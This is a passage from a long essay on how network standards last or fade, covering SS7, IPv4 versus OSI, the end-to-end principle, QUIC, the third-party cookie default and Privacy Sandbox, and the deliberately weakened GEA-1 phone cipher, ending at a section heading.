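Carriers have mostly responded by filtering out suspicious requests. 4G networks use a newer signalling protocol, Diameter, and 5G has another, but carriers keep SS7 for older phones, roaming and many text messages. A carrier that dropped SS7 on its own would lose contact with carriers that still used it. Diameter still relies on some of the same trust between carriers, so retiring SS7 would not by itself end the tracking. In March 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission asked carriers what they were doing about location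 tracking through both protocols.

### Networks that closed

Other dominant designs have ended on a date their owners chose. In the early 1980s France's telephone administration began giving households free Minitel terminals that let them look up phone numbers, book trains and exchange messages. France Télécom closed the service on 30 June 2012, after thirty years, though most users had left for the web well before then.

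CDMA, a mobile phone technology that competed with Europe's GSM, had a similar end. American carriers launched it in the mid-1990s, and Verizon switched off its CDMA network at the end of 2022, a few months after KDDI did the same in Japan. Both companies had moved to the 4G standard that the GSM carriers also used. For several years they sold phones that worked on both the old and new networks, so most customers switched without noticing when they bought a new handset. Closing the old network also freed its radio frequencies for the new one.

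Older mobile networks sometimes outlast newer ones. German carriers closed 3G in 2021 and kept 2G, and British carriers closed 3G in 2024 and 2025 while planning to run 2G until as late as 2033. Australia closed its networks in the opposite order, shutting down its last 2G network in 2018 and 3G in 2024. Japan's last 2G network closed in 2012, and the big American carriers shut down 3G in 2022. Alarms, lifts, electricity meters and emergency-call equipment in cars often depend on 2G, and replacing them means sending somebody to each one. 3G mainly served phones, which people replace every few years anyway.

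Verizon and France Télécom could each close a network because they owned it. Nobody owns IPv4 or SS7, so no company can set a date for everyone else to stop using them.

### Lifetimes of ordinary standards

Several researchers have avoided relying on famous cases like IPv4 and Minitel by taking whole catalogues of standards and recording when each one ended.

Tamura (2017), in *Empirical Analysis*, studied 4,483 Japanese industrial standards that were no longer in force. They had lasted 30.0 years on average, with averages of 36.0 years in shipbuilding, 26.3 in electronics and 14.6 in information processing. These figures leave out the roughly 12,000 Japanese standards still in force, and computing is so young that few of its standards could have lasted forty years. After Tamura controlled for other differences, such as whether a standard had been amended and the decade in which it ended,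 how long standards lasted no longer differed significantly between information processing and civil engineering.

*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics* (Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, 2011) followed 6,296 information and telecommunications standards, issued between 1990 and 2006, until 2010. The versions that had ended by then had lasted only 3.5 years on average. This average makes international standards seem much shorter-lived than they are, because it leaves out versions that were still in force, and the study covered too short a period to record any lifetime over twenty years. Most of the versions that ended were also replaced by a newer version of the same standard. Lifetimes differed greatly between standards bodies. Fewer than half the versions from JTC1, the main international committee for information technology, lasted more than three years, compared with well over 90 per cent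 of those from the ITU's telecommunications arm.

In a later version of the study, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann separated upgrades from replacements, counting a standard as replaced when its standards body withdrew it without a direct successor. Of 3,551 standards issued between 1988 and 2008, only 367 had been replaced by 2010, too few to give a median. That is about 1 per cent per year of observation, and if the rate stayed constant, half would be replaced after 68 years. In the wider set of 7,625 standards from which these came, about a quarter had gone. If Baron and colleagues observed that set for about as long on average, half would be gone after roughly thirty years. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond two decades of data. In the 2011 version, they also found that the risk of replacement is highest in the first few years and then falls to almost nothing, so a standard that survives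 those years may last longer than either estimate suggests.

Catalogues record how long a standard's document lasted, not how long people used the standard, and most of the standards in these samples were never dominant.

Many technical standards are never widely adopted. Guérin reports that about 60 per cent of a random sample of 200 IETF standards came into wide use among their intended users. Claims that early standards last for decades apply only to those that were widely adopted.

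### What predicts a long life

Upgrading seems to protect a standard from replacement. Baron and colleagues found that an upgrade temporarily lowers the risk of replacement, and in Tamura's data amended standards lasted about 17 years longer than others, after controlling for other factors. Part of that gap probably arises because standards that last longer have more chances to be amended. Japan reviews its standards every five years, so a standard that lasts 35 years has had seven chances, compared with one for a standard that lasts five. Blind (2008) found in *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* that faster technological change shortens the life of standards.

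In Baron and colleagues' data, a standard that many others cited was also less likely to be replaced, presumably because replacing it would mean changing the others too. Patents had a larger effect. The rate of replacement was 60 per cent lower if a company had declared a patent that every user of the standard would need. The owners of such patents earn royalties while the standard survives, so they have reason to improve it and to resist a successor. Companies may also prefer to declare patents on standards they expect to last, but the difference remained when Baron and colleagues compared standards with similar characteristics.

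Research on protocol adoption helps explain why old designs survive, since whatever makes a newcomer fail helps the incumbent last. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017), by Guérin and several colleagues, examined about 250 IETF standards and found that protocols needing adoption across the whole internet faced greater challenges. Guérin's slides add two more handicaps, an incumbent and incompatibility with the earlier version. *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) found that compatibility was key for new versions of a protocol but not for entirely new ones.

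McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, reran the analysis on 251 standards, then added information about authors and emails for the 155 where it was available. Given one success and one failure, their best model picked out the success about 84 per cent of the time. Protocols were more likely to come into use if only the machines at each end of a connection had to adopt them, and less likely if they might require changes everywhere. The model also used the number of times other IETF standards cited a protocol in its first year, but these citations may be an early sign of success as much as a cause of it.

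IPv6 had nearly every handicap on the list. It faced an incumbent, was incompatible with it, needed adoption everywhere, and required changes to other protocols. Guérin's model put its chance of success at 1.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a protocol without the last three handicaps, though probably no one could have lengthened the address without changing other protocols. The model did not account for the approaching shortage of addresses, which eventually made IPv6 worth adopting despite its handicaps. But the shortage only brought IPv6 into use alongside IPv4, and no comparable pressure yet forces anyone to turn IPv4 off.

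## What became of the internet's founding values after it beat OSI

IPv4 has been in use for more than forty years. The engineers who built it had strong views about who should control a network. They had to defend those views in public, because in the 1980s most governments and big computer companies backed a rival set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The dispute left a good record of what the winning side valued, so it is possible to check how much of what they valued has lasted.

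### Who should control the network

Both sides used packet switching, which cuts messages into small packets instead of reserving a line for each conversation. They disagreed about how much the network should do with the packets. In a virtual circuit, the network sets up a connection before any data moves, then delivers the packets in order and resends any that are lost. In a datagram network, each packet carries its own destination address and travels independently. Some packets arrive late, out of order or not at all, and the computers at the two ends have to reorder them and resend the missing ones.

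The historian Andrew Russell describes the dispute in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies wanted to protect their revenues and favoured virtual circuits, which worked much like the telephone service. An international group of researchers preferred a datagram design by the French engineer Louis Pouzin. In 1975 they submitted a datagram protocol to the ITU's telegraph and telephone committee, where telecom engineers rejected it as risky and untested. Pouzin remarked that the committee accepted packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". Over the next three years the French government withdrew funding for his research network.

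Vint Cerf, the American who had chaired the group, resigned and joined ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. There he and Robert Kahn directed the development of TCP/IP, which drew on Pouzin's datagrams. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves each packet towards its destination. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end and numbers the data, puts it in order and resends any that is lost.

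Other members of the group took their case to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which set up the OSI committee in 1977, so OSI too began as a challenge to IBM and the telephone monopolies. But any interested party could join, and the incumbents joined too. IBM's representatives steered the discussions to suit the company. The computer engineers and the telephone engineers never agreed on whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, so they put both into OSI as options.

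In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Crocker (2026) recalls that the OSI world still assumed that carriers would be tightly controlled monopolies. An address in X.400, the OSI email system, had to name the carrier that handled the mail. Some people's business cards listed several very long addresses that differed only in the carrier's name.

The two camps also made decisions differently. By Crocker's account, OSI committees aimed for unanimity, worked at occasional long meetings and charged for their documents. Internet engineers worked largely by email, gave their documents away and often built prototypes while still writing the specification. On a 1992 slide, David Clark wrote that the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means strong agreement that a few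 objectors can't block. On the same slide, which opens Russell (2014), *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, Clark also weighed an open process that would "let all voices be heard" against a closed one that would "make progress".

Russell thinks OSI was in one important sense the more open project. Sullivan (2026) summarised the argument in the same mailing-list thread, saying that OSI's committees had to reconcile many countries and companies, while the internet's engineers could move faster because they had to satisfy a single customer, the US Defense Department. Crocker replied that decisions were not made centrally despite the central funding, because the daily work depended on agreement among very independent people.

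### Two government mandates

By the mid-1980s OSI looked certain to win. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI. Britain published an OSI profile for government purchasing in 1988. The United States published its own the same year, adopted it as a federal standard in February 1989 and required agencies to use it in their purchasing from 15 August 1990.

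The American rule was weaker than it sounded. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, set out its limits on behalf of the internet's senior technical board, which was officially committed to running OSI alongside TCP/IP. The rule covered new networks and major upgrades, but not equipment that agencies already had. Agencies could buy other protocols for the same network, their heads could grant waivers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the rule, had no duty to enforce it. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) confirmed that agencies could keep buying other products "for the indefinite future". According to a history quoted in Purvy's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), many network administrators resisted the policy and kept running TCP/IP, since the rule governed only what they bought.

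When ARPA switched the ARPANET to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, it stopped supporting the older protocol, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. The 1990 rule, by contrast, let an agency buy OSI software, leave it unused and keep exchanging mail over TCP/IP.

TCP/IP was also cheaper and further along. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, and companies could use it for free. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) argues that this head start mattered greatly because of network effects. Thirteen years after the OSI committee began, Cerf and Mills noted that OSI still lacked complete standards for routing, network management and directories. In 1995 the US government began to accept internet protocols in place of OSI ones.

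One government agency had paid for the winning protocols, helped to distribute them and forced their first users to adopt them, so their success was not a victory of the market over the state. Official backing for OSI came later and came with much weaker requirements.

### The revolt of 1992

The internet's engineers nearly adopted part of OSI. In 1992, with IPv4 addresses running short, their senior board recommended replacing IPv4 with OSI's datagram protocol, the ConnectionLess Network Protocol (CLNP). Hundreds of engineers at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, protested and then removed the leaders responsible.

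Russell attributes this to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, called that a gross mischaracterisation. In Crocker's view, CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning, but the board chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates, and this brought long-standing resentment of the board to a head. If Crocker is right, the engineers were defending their way of making decisions more than any particular design.

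A victory for OSI also might not have given the telephone companies control. CLNP, an OSI protocol, used datagrams, and NIST's 1991 profile made OSI's virtual-circuit service optional, so an American network built on OSI would probably have carried datagrams too. European carriers might have chosen virtual circuits, so the contest may have mattered more in Europe.

### The end-to-end principle

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made the best-known argument for a simple network in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They pointed out that some functions work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end, so the network can't provide them by itself.

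Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk might misread the file, a program might copy it wrongly, the network might lose a packet, or either machine might crash partway through. A perfect network would remove only one of these problems. To be sure the copy is correct, the receiving program has to read the finished file back from its own disk and calculate a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly differ if the data has changed. If the checksum doesn't match the original's, the program starts again. Since this check also catches network errors, the network doesn't have to be perfect.

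Programmers at MIT assumed that their network kept their files safe because it checked packets on each link. But one of the computers that joined the links developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, while the data was in its memory and no check applied. This corrupted some of an operating system's source code, and its owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

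A simple network still has to be reasonably reliable. If it loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Some error checking inside the network is therefore worthwhile because it speeds up transfers. Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* makes its case purely on engineering grounds. It observes that much of the debate over datagrams and virtual circuits was about end-to-end arguments, but it does not discuss users' freedom or the power of telephone companies. Others did connect the principle to those concerns. One engineer interviewed for ten Oever's *This is not how we imagined it* (2021) said that some colleagues treated it as an ethical principle, under which the network should let people communicate and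 should not itself become a form of control. The engineer saw it as both an engineering principle and an ethical one.

### Machines in the middle

ten Oever found that engineers paired the end-to-end principle with two others. Permissionless innovation means that anyone can try out a new protocol between two machines without asking whoever runs the network. Openness means that any machine can join the network and reach any other.

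Middleboxes, devices inside the network that inspect, change or block traffic, weakened all three. Engineers published address translation as a stopgap in 1994, two years after the revolt in Cambridge. It blocked incoming connections and so divided the internet's machines into servers, which anyone can contact, and clients, which can only make requests. Many firewalls have the same effect. Many smartphones have more storage and processing power than the early web servers, but they can't act as servers on most networks. Network operators also installed equipment that gave some kinds of traffic priority over others.

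CLNP had longer addresses than IPv4, so adopting it in 1992 might have reduced the need for address translators. But it was as incompatible with IPv4 as IPv6 later was, and networks would have had the same reasons to delay switching.

Middleboxes also made new protocols harder to introduce, a problem engineers call ossification. A device that handles only the common protocols may discard anything else. The IETF published the Stream Control Transmission Protocol (SCTP) in 2000 for telephone networks and later adapted it for faster general data transfer. SCTP did everything its designers wanted in the laboratory, but it never worked to any significant extent on the public internet. A former SCTP developer told ten Oever that there were "too many things in the way", and gave address translators as the classic example.

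### Testing whether TCP could still change

TCP has a built-in way to add features. A computer can include an option in the packet that opens a connection, and uses the feature only if the other computer answers with the same option. In 2011 the newest option in common use dated from 1996, before most middleboxes existed.

In *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*, Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011) measured what middleboxes would do to a newer TCP extension. Between September 2010 and April 2011, they and volunteers ran a test program on 142 networks in 24 countries. The program sent unusual packets to a server on a network without middleboxes. The server sent back a copy of the control information it had received, and the program compared this with what it had sent.

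| Type of connection | Paths tested | Paths that let an unknown option through |
|---|---|---|
| A port number with no assigned use | 135 | 129 (96%) |
| Encrypted web traffic | 142 | 133 (94%) |
| Ordinary web traffic | 142 | 122 (86%) |

On the remaining paths, a middlebox removed the option but let the connection proceed without it. Mobile networks interfered most, with 8 of the 20 removing the option from ordinary web traffic. On at least a quarter of all paths, something interfered with TCP in ways beyond basic firewalling. Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but only within tight limits.

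Multipath TCP, which lets a phone use wifi and a mobile network at the same time, had to fit those limits. The simplest design would number the data once and split it between the two routes. Each route would then carry a sequence with gaps, and about a quarter of paths failed when the receiver acknowledged data that a middlebox had not seen. The designers instead numbered the data separately on each route and added a second set of numbers so the receiver could put everything back in order. They also had to cope with firewalls that rewrite the per-route numbers as a security measure.

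Most of the volunteers belonged to the IETF community or to related research projects, and 80 of the 142 networks were in Japan, Britain or the United States, so the percentages may not hold for the whole internet. They are also fifteen years old. But they suggest why SCTP failed while Multipath TCP could work. If a middlebox removes the Multipath TCP option, the connection falls back to ordinary TCP, whereas a connection that depends on an entirely new protocol like SCTP may fail altogether.

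### Principles without the practice

ten Oever's study is the most direct attempt to find out what happened to the founding values. ten Oever attended 11 IETF meetings between March 2014 and July 2018, took part in its mailing lists and interviewed 25 of its leaders and RFC authors. The study also includes a computer analysis of the language of RFCs and mailing lists and of who employed the documents' authors, as well as a close reading of about 45 RFCs.

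The engineers described the three principles remarkably consistently, although the network no longer followed them. Control had moved from the machines at the edges to the network operators and the companies that sold them equipment. Ten Oever argues that the principles had helped undermine each other. Address translation let more machines join the network, as openness required, and operators needed nobody's permission to install it. But it broke the end-to-end principle, which made new protocols harder to try. The IETF, whose long-time participants like to say they are "not the protocol police", had no means of stopping this.

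The IETF had also changed. University researchers and government contractors had once produced most of its work, but company employees had largely replaced them. Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Google were among the most common employers of RFC authors. The IETF still said on its website that it tried to avoid policy and business questions. ten Oever concludes that corporate interests had gained at the expense of end users, and that the old principles now served as cover for this.

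The evidence that control moved is stronger than the evidence that this harmed users. Ten Oever did not measure whether users were better or worse off. The interviewees were mostly veterans, who may remember the early internet fondly, and ten Oever took part in the IETF as an activist and engineer as well as a researcher. Translators kept the internet growing when addresses ran short, and many users wanted the protection of a firewall. People could still invent new applications, as long as these ran over protocols that middleboxes already accepted.

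The protocol survived, but only part of the value built into it did. IP still carries datagrams, and TCP still runs mainly at the two ends of a connection. But most people's machines can no longer receive a connection from a stranger, and for years hardly anyone could introduce a new protocol at TCP's level. This is roughly what the tussle argument predicts, since operators and users acquired new interests and the network changed to suit them while the IP standard stayed much the same. Equality between machines, which the three principles were supposed to guarantee, was probably lost first, because address translation began to erode it before most of today's users were online.

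### QUIC and the return of the endpoints

In 2012 Google began work on a protocol called QUIC, which could do much of what SCTP was meant to do. It runs inside UDP, a simple older protocol that most middleboxes let through, and encrypts most of its control information along with the content. A middlebox can read and change TCP's packet numbers and acknowledgements, but with QUIC it can read little more than the addresses, the port numbers and a few fields needed for delivery. Because middleboxes can't come to rely on details they can't read, engineers remain free to change those details later.

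Google succeeded with QUIC where SCTP's developers had failed, largely because it controlled both ends of the connection. It owned the most popular browser and a fast worldwide network of servers, so it could test new versions on some of its users and compare the results. It also hired engineers who had worked on SCTP. A network operator that blocked QUIC risked slowing its own customers' searches and email. Google then took QUIC to the IETF, which made it more likely that others would adopt it and that makers of middleboxes would let it pass.

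QUIC carried between 2.1 and 9.1 per cent of internet traffic, and 42.1 per cent of Google's own, according to measurements from January 2018 that ten Oever cites. The IETF did not publish QUIC as a standard until May 2021, so its share today is probably larger.

ten Oever's interviewees disagreed about who gained. One saw the pendulum swinging back from network operators to end users. Another said that Google makes a lot of money by ensuring that nobody gets between it and the user. Both may be right. When somebody watches YouTube in Chrome, QUIC hides more of the connection from their internet provider, but Google writes the software at both ends and learns as much about the viewer as it did before.

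QUIC restored the end-to-end principle in its technical sense, because the network again carries data it can't alter. It did much less for permissionless innovation, since getting a new protocol past the middleboxes took a company of Google's size. It did not make machines equal again, because address translators still block incoming connections.

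## Privacy choices of the 1990s and how long they lasted

QUIC hides much of a connection from the network, but not from the website at the other end. Websites have been able to use cookies to recognise visitors since September 1994, when Netscape released a test version of its Navigator browser that supported them. A cookie is a short piece of text that a server sends to a browser, which returns it whenever it contacts that server again. Without cookies, a server treats every request as if it came from a new visitor, and an online shop has difficulty keeping track of what is in a customer's basket. Lou Montulli, a Netscape engineer, wrote the specification after one of the company's customers asked for a way to keep track of this kind of information.

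Cookies also made it easy to track people, because a web page often contains pieces from other companies' servers. Suppose someone opens a newspaper's page that includes an ad from an advertising network. The browser fetches the ad automatically, and the network's server sends it with a cookie containing the number 4711. A week later the same person reads about diabetes on another site that uses the network. When the browser requests an ad for that page, it sends back 4711 and normally the page's address. The network can now add the diabetes page to its record of browser 4711, even though the person never chose to visit the network. Cookies like this one, which come from a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting, are called third-party cookies.

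### The rule of 1997

Engineers began discussing a common standard in April 1995. One of them, Brian Behlendorf, proposed an identifier that the browser would choose and control, and which would last only until the user closed the browser. David Kristol of Bell Labs proposed a simpler version of Netscape's idea with more controls for the user. In December the IETF asked a small group, led by Kristol, to settle on one design. Netscape's design was only 15 months old, but so many people already used it that the group soon decided to build on it.

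In February 1996 the group recognised that third-party cookies threatened privacy. This was early, since DoubleClick, which became a leading advertising network, had incorporated only the month before. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, wrote most of the text on third parties. The group chose a strict default partly because it thought Europeans would expect one.

In February 1997, the IETF published the result as RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, which Kristol wrote with Montulli, the inventor of the cookie. "Users must have control over sessions in order to ensure privacy," they wrote (Kristol and Montulli, 1997). They barred browsers from exchanging cookies with an unrelated site when the user had no chance to review the request first, as with an ad that loads by itself. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted the restriction, but it had to be off by default.

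Advertising networks protested. They had not known the IETF was writing a cookie standard, although anyone could have taken part. The rule would still have let them show ads, but it would have made it hard to choose those ads by tracking people from site to site, and many had built their business on that tracking.

Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. Netscape added a setting to refuse them, apparently in response to the debate. Both companies were giving their browsers away and selling server software to businesses, which wanted targeted advertising. Few users overrode the default. In 2001 the analytics company WebSideStory reported that users had rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies in more than a billion page views. Many users probably didn't know that cookies existed, so the low rate doesn't show that they approved of tracking.

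The IETF may have missed its best chance by delaying. The group had essentially finished its text after seven months, but the IETF took another seven to publish it. During those fourteen months, Internet Explorer became a serious competitor to Navigator and advertising networks became common. A rule published in mid-1996 would have had fewer opponents, though Netscape could still have ignored it.

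In January 2000, news broke that DoubleClick, which was merging with a marketing database company, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge. The news led to a federal investigation, but browser makers kept the default.

### How the written standard gave way

The IETF repeated its rule in a revised standard in October 2000, and the major browser makers largely ignored it again. A third version, released in April 2011, let browsers adopt whatever policy they wished on third-party cookies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Third-party cookies*.

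The IETF's steering group approved a fourth version of the cookie standard in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). Two of its editors work for Google and one for Apple, whose browsers treat third-party cookies in opposite ways. Bingler, West and Wilander (2025) recommend in *Cookies* that browsers be as restrictive as they can without breaking websites, but they don't require any particular approach. They write that it is "too early to declare consensus" on how to reduce the harm cookies do to privacy, almost 29 years after the IETF told browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default.

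The IETF could not enforce its rule. Browser companies decided what most people's computers did, and the written standard moved towards the default setting in their browsers.

### Browsers that changed their minds

Some browser makers later adopted something close to the 1997 rule without any standard requiring it. Safari blocks third-party cookies. Firefox accepts them but by default stores a separate set for each site, so the advertising network in the example would receive one number on the newspaper's site and a different one on the health site. Smashing Magazine's *Reliably Detecting Third-Party Cookie Blocking In 2025* (2025) dates this default to Firefox 102, which came out in 2022. Brave blocks tracking cookies, and Microsoft's Edge blocks some trackers.

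All these browsers can handle the same cookies, so their different defaults come from their makers' choices. This is good evidence that a protocol does not hold a value in place by itself. Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so it had less to lose from blocking third-party cookies than a company that depends on advertising. Changing the default still causes problems, because some sites use third-party cookies for harmless purposes, such as keeping a customer logged in across several of a company's websites. MDN's *Third-party cookies*, a reference page for web developers, notes that browsers contain exceptions to keep popular sites working.

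### Google's plan and its retreat

Google planned to follow, and in 2019 it announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let advertisers do without third-party cookies, which Chrome would then phase out. The tools moved much of the work from advertisers' servers into the browser. With Topics, Chrome would work out a few broad interests from a person's recent browsing and share some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. With Protected Audience, a shoe shop could have Chrome record that somebody had looked at its shoes, and Chrome would later run the ad auction on that person's device.

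According to Fortune (2024), Google dropped FLoC, the proposal that Topics replaced, after digital rights campaigners warned that it would worsen discrimination. Several studies found that an observer who collected Topics' disclosures over time could sometimes recognise the same person on different sites.

The plan also raised a competition problem, because Google's rivals depended on third-party cookies to learn about people, while Google could learn a great deal from its own services. In early 2021 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining whether removing the cookies would give Google's advertising products an unfair advantage. In 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to the CMA about how it would develop the replacements.

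Google kept postponing the phase-out of third-party cookies in Chrome. In mid-2022 it moved the date to the second half of 2024, and in April 2024 to early 2025. In July 2024 it announced that Chrome would keep the cookies and offer users a choice, and in April 2025 it dropped the new prompt planned for that choice. The law firm Hunton reports that Google cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry.

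On 17 October 2025 Google also gave up most of the replacements. Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire Topics, Protected Audience and several other tools, partly because few companies used them. The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day. All 15 responses to the CMA's consultation had opposed this, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*. Google had switched off third-party cookies for 1 per cent of Chrome users as a test. Twelve days after the announcement, Lin (2025) told developers in *PSA* that Chrome would switch them back on.

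Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default. As of September 2026, MDN listed it as blocking them only in Incognito (private browsing) mode or when a user changes the settings. Google's help page *Delete, allow, and manage cookies in Chrome* describes the same two exceptions. Netscape's 1994 default therefore remains in the world's most popular browser, which Google released 14 years later.

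### What advertisers used instead

In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and recorded which tools they used. Most of the Privacy Sandbox tools had only a handful of users, and their use was falling before Google retired them. Three-quarters of the sites still used ordinary long-lasting third-party cookies.

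Low adoption may have been as much a result of Google's retreat as a reason for it. Earlier studies had found Topics on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of websites during testing, and Protected Audience on about 25 per cent at its peak. Once Google said cookies would stay, advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems around a substitute.

The exception was CHIPS, a tool that lets a site have the browser keep a cookie separate for each website, much as Firefox does by default. Half of the sites used it. A developer only has to add one attribute to an existing cookie, whereas Topics and Protected Audience required advertisers to change how they chose and sold ads. Sites that use CHIPS can still set ordinary cookies, so we can learn little from its spread about whether tracking declined.

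Tracking would probably have developed even if browsers had obeyed the 1997 rule. Bingler and colleagues point out that companies can track people without cookies, and a large site can still build profiles of its own visitors. Europe and California have passed laws that require companies to tell people about the cookies they set. But cookies made it easy to follow people across unrelated sites, and the default let advertisers do so without persuading anyone to allow it.

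### A phone cipher with a hidden weakness

A second privacy choice of the 1990s was GEA-1, a cipher that encrypted data between the phone and the base station when mobile phones began to use GPRS, a data service on 2G networks. Its designers finished it in 1998, and the industry did not publish how it worked. An anonymous source eventually gave the design to a team of European researchers that included Christof Beierle of Ruhr-Universität Bochum, and the team published its analysis in 2021.

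GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key, so an eavesdropper should have to try up to 2⁶⁴ keys, or about 18 billion billion. The cipher uses the key to set the starting positions of three registers, strings of bits that together produce the stream used to scramble the data. Two of the registers have 64 bits between them, so they should have 2⁶⁴ possible combined starting positions, but the researchers found only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

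An eavesdropper can exploit this by listing what the third register could produce, then trying each of the 1.1 trillion positions of the other two until the combination matches a short piece of the stream. That piece is easy to get because parts of a message, such as its header, are predictable. The 2021 attack needed about 44 gigabytes of memory. Amzaleg and Dinur reduced this to about 4 megabytes in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*. They recovered keys on a laptop in an average of two and a half hours. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ attempts would take around 4,800 years.

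### How researchers inferred intent

The researchers concluded that somebody had weakened GEA-1 on purpose. Its 40-bit strength was suspicious in itself, because 40 bits was a common limit in 1990s export rules, which restricted the sale of strong encryption abroad. But a careless designer can also produce a weak cipher, so they tested how often such a weakness would occur by chance.

The researchers generated a million random variations on the relevant part of the design, and none came close to being as weak as the real one. That result alone suggests only that the chance of a random design being so weak is below about three in a million. The team's final estimate was much smaller, presumably extrapolated from how often milder weaknesses appeared. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares that chance to getting all six numbers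 right in the German lottery twice in a row, or about one in 200 trillion.

Beierle and two colleagues later showed how to construct such a cipher efficiently, so the designers could plausibly have done the same. GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, also falls short of 64-bit strength, but the researchers found no comparable flaw in how it sets its registers and no sign that anyone had weakened it deliberately. The evidence that GEA-1 was weakened deliberately is circumstantial but very strong.

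The choice favoured governments that wanted to read foreign communications. Unlike the interception features that phone standards include openly, this weakness gave access to anybody who discovered it. It also misled customers, who had no way of knowing that a 64-bit key gave them only 40-bit protection.

### A ban that phones ignored

The United States relaxed most of its export limits in 2000, but phones kept GEA-1. ETSI, the standards body responsible for the cipher, banned it in new phones from 2013. In 2021 the researchers still found it in current iPhones and Android phones. As with cookies, a written rule favouring privacy had little effect on products already in use.

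The researchers thought the danger to users was small by then, because most mobile data travelled over 4G and most websites and apps added their own encryption. Amzaleg and Dinur are more concerned, and note that an attacker might be able to force a modern phone back to the weak cipher. The industry has since added tests to check that GEA-1 is switched off in new phones before they go on sale.

GEA-2 was harder to remove. ETSI decided after the 2021 findings that phones should eventually stop supporting it, but the specification still required it when Amzaleg and Dinur wrote their paper the following year. Several parties had to agree to the change. The attack on GEA-2 was also less practical, which may have made removal seem less urgent. The fastest version required the eavesdropper to know 12,800 consecutive bits of the stream.

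### Export ciphers on the web

Export rules weakened web encryption too, but openly. In the 1990s American companies such as Netscape shipped international versions of their software with "export-grade" ciphers. These used 40-bit keys to encrypt the data and 512-bit keys to set up the connection, a task that requires much longer keys. Researchers publicly broke a 512-bit key of this type in 1999, and by 2000 most companies no longer had to use export-grade ciphers. Many servers kept supporting them so that old software could still connect.

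In 2015 researchers revealed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that used this leftover support against modern users. A browser begins a secure connection by listing the ciphers it can use. An attacker between the browser and the server could change that list to request an export-grade cipher. If the server still supported one, it would reply with a 512-bit key. In FREAK, a programming error made some browsers accept this key although they had not requested it, while Logjam exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. The attacker could then break the short key and read the traffic.

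Supporting an obsolete cipher had seemed harmless because modern browsers would normally choose a better one. The attacks made the risk obvious, and browser makers and website operators soon began removing the weak options, about fifteen years after the export rules that created them had ceased to matter.

### Interest and inertia

The export ciphers survived mainly because nobody had a pressing reason to remove them, even though doing so was a small job. Phone makers gained nothing from GEA-1 by 2021, and website operators gained very little from 512-bit keys. Once researchers showed the risks, the industry could add a test or change a setting without threatening anyone's income.

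Publicity had much less effect on third-party cookies. Newspapers were writing about them by 1997, and a federal investigation followed three years later. Advertisers had the money and the motive to defend the browser default that allowed them. Over time, Google had further reasons to keep that default, because regulators worried about competition and some websites relied on the cookies for logins. Safari and Firefox were able to change their defaults, but Google's attempt to change Chrome's showed how many other companies had come to depend on it.

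The age of GEA-1 is weaker evidence of lock-in than the age of the cookie default, because outsiders could hardly campaign against a weakness they didn't know about, while the cookie default survived nearly thirty years of open argument. The two explanations can also overlap. Some of the resistance to blocking cookies comes from old login systems that nobody wants to rewrite, and any intelligence agency exploiting GEA-1 would have had good reason to keep quiet.

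## Whether the rules of standards bodies outlast the technology

The IETF's 1997 rule on cookies failed because browser makers ignored it. Standards bodies also make rules about their own work, such as what they refuse to standardise and what members may charge for patents, and keeping these rules depends less on outsiders. A committee can replace a cipher or an address format and go on working much as before, so its rules about its own work might last longer than its technical designs.

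Government access to communications is a good test of this idea. In the 1990s, telephone and internet engineers both faced demands to build wiretapping into their standards, and the two groups responded in opposite ways.

### The power to stop a telegram

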